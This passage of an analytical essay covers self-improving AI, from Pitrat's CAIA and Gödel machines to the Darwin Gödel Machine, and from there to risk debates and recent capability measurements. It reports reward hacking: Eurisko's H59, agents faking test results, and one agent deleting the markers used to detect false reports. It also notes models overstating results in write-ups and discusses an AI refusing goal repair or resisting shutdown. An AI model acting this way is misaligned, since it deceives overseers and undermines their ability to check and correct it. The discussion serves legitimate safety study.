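Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, and ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". The machine runs the replacement if the switchbit is 1 and carries on as before if it is 0. The function u is the machine's expected total reward from then until the end of its life. The machine must prove that its expected reward is higher if it switches now than if it does not.

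Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better replacement that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite "globally optimal" in the sense that making it now is better than waiting for an alternative. The new program need not be the best possible one, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the axioms. The machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

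Useful proofs are hard for the Gödel machine to find because they must cover its whole future. Even if a new routine runs faster, the machine must still prove that installing it will increase total reward in an environment that the axioms may describe only roughly. Porcheron could evaluate his compiled metarules by timing them.

The search can also be very slow. Schmidhuber's method tries programs that might generate a proof and gives less time to longer ones, so each extra bit of length roughly doubles the total time. If the shortest suitable program is 100 bits long and nothing else guides the search, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Better theorem provers can shorten the search, but they don't supply accurate axioms about the world.

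In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe a further obstacle. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Then

if T proves (□φ → φ), T also proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. If T could prove this for every statement φ, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

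Suppose that an AI acts only after proving in T that an action is good, and is considering a more capable successor that follows the same rule. Because it can't list everything the successor will do, it would like to reason that the successor will act only on proofs in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the middle step. If T can prove a weaker system sound, the AI can approve a successor that uses that system, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

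The obstacle affects a Gödel machine mainly when a rewrite replaces the part that finds and acts on proofs, because the value of that rewrite depends on later proofs being right. The machine can still check a particular change, such as a faster sorting routine with the same output. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle. They treated pure proof as a simplified model, since a practical AI would also have to reason with probabilities.

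According to Starynkevitch, Pitrat held that experiment matters most and that theoretical limits, including Gödel's theorems, do not matter in practice because they affect people too. For example, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but CAIA did not need one because it could break out of a loop it had entered. Pitrat was right that a system can improve without proofs. But Eurisko's heuristic H59 earned an excellent record by corrupting the measure used to judge it, so a system that relies on experiment needs a measure that it can't corrupt.

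### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts Pitrat's side of this argument. Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial, so they tested the changes instead. They began with a simple coding agent, a language model from 2024 with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, and uses the agent's past failures to choose an improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make that improvement. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak agent may have strong descendants.

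After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in published software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications, so that better agents could not apply their skill to the next change. This version also improved, but less, which suggests that some of the gain came from getting better at self-modification. Both CAIA and Eurisko lack such a comparison. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

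The system also produced a new form of H59's trick. Some agents had reported running tests that they never ran, and had made up the results. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to reduce these false reports, which they detected using markers in the agents' logs that recorded real tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the detector had nothing to find. The researchers could trace the change because they had kept every agent's history. Lenat had put his safeguard where Eurisko could not change it, but this agent could edit the code that produced the markers.

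The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others presented in late 2025, deals more directly with the ability to improve. It is based on the finding that an agent's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so it judges an agent by its descendants' scores. Wang and colleagues report better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine's with less computing time. A similar measure would have suited CAIA, whose versions Pitrat judged largely by the problems they could solve.

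In the 2026 paper *Hyperagents*, Zhang and other colleagues let the system also rewrite the procedure that generates its modifications. The system added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, and these additions also helped when the researchers moved it to a different kind of task. This is evidence that the system got better at improving itself, although people still chose the tasks and tests.

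## Did Pitrat think self-improving systems dangerous, and what does his work add to the risk debate?

Pitrat did not think self-improving systems especially dangerous, and he thought giving up on building them would be irresponsible. His reassurance depends on designers choosing how their systems behave, which was largely true of CAIA but is much less true of today's language models. His more useful contribution to the debate is a point about measurement, that a system can take over more and more of its own development without producing visibly better results.

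Pitrat addressed the danger in "N'oublions pas l'IA forte !" ("Let's not forget strong AI!"), a 2018 article in *Bulletin No 100* of AFIA, the French association for AI. He wrote that people should not fixate on AI systems taking power, because this worry rests on the debatable assumption that their intelligence will be like ours. Evolution favoured domineering and aggressive creatures, but he asked why we would give our AI systems that behaviour. He added that people would still have to get used to living with beings more intelligent than themselves. Another contributor to the same issue went further and called the fear of losing control unfounded.

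Pitrat was right that an intelligent system need not want to dominate. But his question assumes that a system behaves badly only if someone gives it bad behaviour. Nobody programmed Eurisko's heuristic H59 to claim credit for other heuristics' discoveries, or told an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove the markers that exposed false reports. Both behaviours arose because the systems favoured whatever scored well.

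In the same article, Pitrat recalled that when he first encountered computers, in 1958, he and his colleagues expected them to solve differential equations and work out payrolls. Nobody imagined what came later. He concluded that strong AI would have "incredible" consequences that nobody could yet picture. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about strong AI, including reassuring ones.

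He also thought strong AI was far away. He did not expect it to take off within ten years, and chose to discuss the next hundred instead. In *Hommage à Jacques Pitrat*, his former student Ganascia (2020) recalls that Pitrat believed in a coming singularity but gave no dates and did not speculate about the disappearance of humanity. Ganascia says Pitrat based his predictions on people's ability to program machines correctly, not just on faster hardware.

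"Singularity" has several meanings in these accounts. Pitrat used it in 2018 for the point at which AI would develop by itself. Baron and Grandbastien (2022), in *Introduction (FR)*, describe it as the creation of general systems that outperform people. Only Sabah, in a footnote of his own, includes humanity's loss of control in the definition. Pitrat's use of the word isn't evidence of fear, and neither is his secrecy about CAIA's code, which colleagues put down to modesty. Baron and Grandbastien quote a 2015 blog post in which he hoped other researchers would finish the work.

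### A conscience for CAIA

Pitrat thought an autonomous system needed both consciousness, to observe its own workings, and a moral conscience, to judge whether its goals and actions were good or bad. French uses one word, *conscience*, for both, but he distinguished them in *Artificial Beings*, which he wrote in English.

His reason was that nobody can foresee everything such a system will do. In the *Note on the Terminology* that opens the book, he points out that a traffic light can work alone for years but is too predictable to count as autonomous. A complex program is predictable in theory, but its behaviour depends on more small operations than anyone could work through. It also depends on the program's history, so the program may make a different decision when the same situation recurs. Pitrat thought such a program could be harder to predict than a person.

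Three of the ten chapters in *Artificial Beings* deal with conscience. They discuss how to implement moral laws, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. The conscience Pitrat built for CAIA only judged the program's research and chose which tasks to do first. CAIA is evidence that a program can use general principles to direct its work. But it solved mathematical problems on a single PC and had little opportunity to harm anyone, so Pitrat could not use it to test whether such principles would restrain a system that could gain by breaking them.

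Pitrat's readers disagree about whether a system should be able to change its own conscience. Sabah describes a robust module that watches over the whole system and follows values that he thinks should stay fixed and out of the system's reach. The module also follows general principles that delay or forbid dangerous operations, such as permanently deleting parts that took a lot of work to create and have long proved effective. The philosopher John Sullins reports nearly the opposite in his review *Artificial beings* (2010), where he says that Pitrat found Asimov's laws too rigid and suggested limited guidelines that artificial agents could learn from and edit.

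Sabah mixes his own ideas with Pitrat's, so Sullins may be closer to the book on this point. Pitrat certainly saw a difficulty, because his first chapter lists modifying one's own conscience among the problems to come. In the 2018 article he wrote that an AI system can change any of its modules, even the ones that replace modules, and use the new version immediately. He recommended making a backup first.

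Fixed rules will fail in unforeseen situations, as Asimov's stories repeatedly show, but a system that can edit its rules can also delete the rule that would have stopped it. Lenat faced this choice with H59 and prevented Eurisko's heuristics from changing a small part of the program, which is close to what Sabah recommends.

Pitrat's ambition for the bootstrap makes the choice harder. He wrote in 2018 that all knowledge of human origin should ultimately disappear from the system. He was discussing methods for solving problems, where this aim makes sense. If it were applied to all the system's knowledge, it would also remove the principles people had written to keep the system in check.

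### Does a machine need to survive?

Sabah reports that Pitrat thought machines could take great risks, and people could regard them as slaves, because survival was not a machine's essential value. The comparison with slaves is awkward, because a slave has wishes that someone else overrides, whereas Pitrat's point was that machines need not share our wishes. He did not treat the relationship between people and machines as settled, though, and *Artificial Beings* has a section on the new conscience people will need in dealing with artificial beings.

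In the 2018 article, Pitrat explained that an AI system can take such risks because it can make any number of copies of itself. If an experiment destroys one, it can start again from another. People are often right to avoid risks, he wrote, but their caution also prevents useful experiments, just as a chess player who never wants to lose will never be very good.

The usual reply comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and later work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, even without a fear of death or an evolved instinct, because it usually can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off.

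Copies weaken the argument that a system would resist being stopped, at least in some cases. Suppose that a system expects to solve 40 more problems this month. If it stops for a day and someone then restarts a copy with the same task, it loses one or two problems and has little reason to resist. It loses all 40 if nobody restarts a copy, or if someone restarts one with a different task, even though in the second case a very similar program goes on running. So a system that is indifferent to the loss of one copy may still have a reason to protect its goal and make sure that some copy can pursue it. Pitrat's advice to save a backup before each change is a harmless example of such protection.

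The reply also has limits, because it applies only to systems that plan ahead and take account of their own shutdown. Pitrat stopped CAIA after about a month each time, and no account suggests that CAIA factored this into its plans. Pitrat's claim was reasonable for CAIA, but it does not apply to a more capable system just because that system is also a machine.

Backups also protect only the program. If CAIA ruined one of its modules, Pitrat could restore the old version. An agent that sends messages, moves money or changes other people's software can cause damage that restoring the agent won't undo.

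### Good, Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber and Lenat on control

Good predicted in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the French version that Porcheron quotes, the machine must instead be docile enough to obey people constantly, so its obedience solves the control problem. Good's original wording implies that people do not yet know how to control the machine and hope to learn how from it, so they would have to trust its answer before they had any means of control.

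Good later became much more pessimistic. He began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that he now suspected "extinction" was the right word instead of "survival". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover.

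Yudkowsky also became more pessimistic, but he worried about the problem from early on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe how to design a benevolent AI. He analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours and how far designers could choose the differences. His analysis is close to Pitrat's point that AI need not inherit human aggression. But Yudkowsky concluded that designers had to work out good goals in detail, whereas Pitrat mostly concluded that they could avoid giving AI bad ones.

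Yudkowsky thinks the goals must be right before self-improvement goes far, because an AI will judge each change to itself by the goals it already has. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI to solve hard problems but accidentally rewards it for the number of problems it solves. The AI solves 1,000 easy ones a month. A repair would make it attempt hard ones instead, and it would solve only 20. That would reduce its success by 98% on its present measure, so it has a reason to refuse the repair. But it would accept an upgrade that let it solve 2,000 easy problems. The mistake therefore remains as the AI becomes more capable. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has this property by design, since it accepts only rewrites that raise its expected reward, whatever that reward measures.

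CAIA suggests a partial answer. Pitrat did not need to get everything right at the start, because he could correct CAIA between versions and it could not prevent the changes. If a person controls each step of a bootstrap, mistakes in the system's goals are tolerable as long as that person understands the system well enough to notice them. But Pitrat wanted AI to take over that person's job eventually, which would remove this protection when the system had become most capable.

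By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer expected developers to solve the problem in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that companies grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, and so cannot reliably choose its goals. They call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Their description of training is the best answer to Pitrat's question about why anyone would give AI dangerous behaviour, because developers can produce behaviour they never chose. It is less clear that extinction must follow, since that also depends on how capable the systems become before people detect the problem and whether people can still correct them at that point.

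Schmidhuber is far less worried. In a 2023 interview with the *Guardian*, he called the rise of AI inevitable and said people should not fear it. He has long argued that the most advanced AIs will set their own goals, take an interest mainly in one another and move into space, where most of the resources are. Like Pitrat, he sees no reason for AI to want to fight people. But an AI could harm people without hostility by using resources they need, and it would have to start with the resources on Earth.

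Lenat worried more about whether people could trust what AI tells them. In his last paper, written in 2023, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models need explicit knowledge and reasoning like Cyc's before they can be trustworthy. The paper does not discuss self-improving systems escaping control, although Lenat had watched a small program corrupt its own scores forty years earlier.

### Progress that only the author can see

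Most AI researchers show progress by getting better results. In the 2018 article, Pitrat argued that this does not work for a bootstrap. If CAIA creates a module that does a job as well as the one he wrote by hand, the results stay the same, but the system now depends on less knowledge from people. He wrote that only the author of a system can see this kind of improvement, and that other scientists can judge a bootstrap properly only when it has finished.

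He also reported that CAIA had 14,000 rules by then, and that it had created a large part of them itself. When he replaced one of his own modules with one that CAIA had made, he said, the new module often did better. This suggests a larger role for CAIA than the 15% in the Yseop post. But he didn't say how many rules CAIA had created or how many modules he had replaced, and he said that nobody else could check this kind of progress.

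This point is uncomfortable for people worried about risk. Suppose a company's AI takes over half the research its employees used to do, and the company's models improve at the same rate as before. Outsiders who follow only the models' test scores will see nothing unusual. They might not learn how much the company depends on its AI until progress speeds up or the employees can no longer follow the work.

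Pitrat hoped that a system's ability to explain itself would help. He distinguished an explanation, which justifies a result, from a meta-explanation, which explains why the system thought of each step. His example was the proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof uses n! + 1, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n, plus 1. None of the numbers from 2 to n divides n! + 1, so it must have a prime factor larger than n. This explains why the proof works, but not why anyone would think of n! + 1. Pitrat had felt the lack of such meta-explanations when he was taught mathematics, and he built CAIA to record the reasons for its choices.

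Such a record would help a supervisor, because a system may reach a good result for a bad reason. Language models have no such list of rules to inspect. Their knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and their written reasoning may leave out what determined an answer. But people may not understand a system made of rules either. Pitrat expected future systems to have so many rules that, in practice, nobody who had not created them could understand them. CAIA was already close to that point, as Starynkevitch found when he failed to adapt a single compilation rule.

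### What AI now contributes to AI research

Models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, but CAIA is a good reason not to treat this as a measure of self-improvement. By 2009 CAIA generated all of its own C code, while Pitrat still decided what each new version should do. A laboratory whose models write all of its code could be in the same position if people choose the experiments and supply the ideas. Code written by models may still speed up research a great deal by saving researchers time, but how much depends on whether coding was what held them up.

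METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures something closer to research ability in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

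Performance is improving very fast on tasks that matter for AI research, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from AI. Companies have also spent more on computing power, and people have found better training methods. Acceleration in the sense that Pitrat and Good had in mind would make each doubling take less time than the last, so a steady doubling time is not evidence of it. In March 2025 METR had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, though it noted that progress might already have sped up in 2024. The shorter doubling time may mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but growing investment could have the same effect.

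Epoch AI, a research group, tested the ability to improve more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

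Together, the two reports suggest that a model may be good at long software tasks but unable to find a new idea that would improve the next model. However, Epoch's test covers only one method, and only the two older models took it without knowing the answer. AI could also speed up progress through many small improvements without inventing anything as good as the human method. The two older models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a laboratory that relied on such reports could misjudge how much its AI had contributed.

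Laboratories could use his measure alongside these tests by recording how many hours people spend on each comparable gain, and whether a person or a model proposed the ideas that worked. A fall in those hours would be strong evidence if the gains were also getting harder to find. But the laboratories would hold these records, so outsiders would learn of the change only if the laboratories published them or governments required access.
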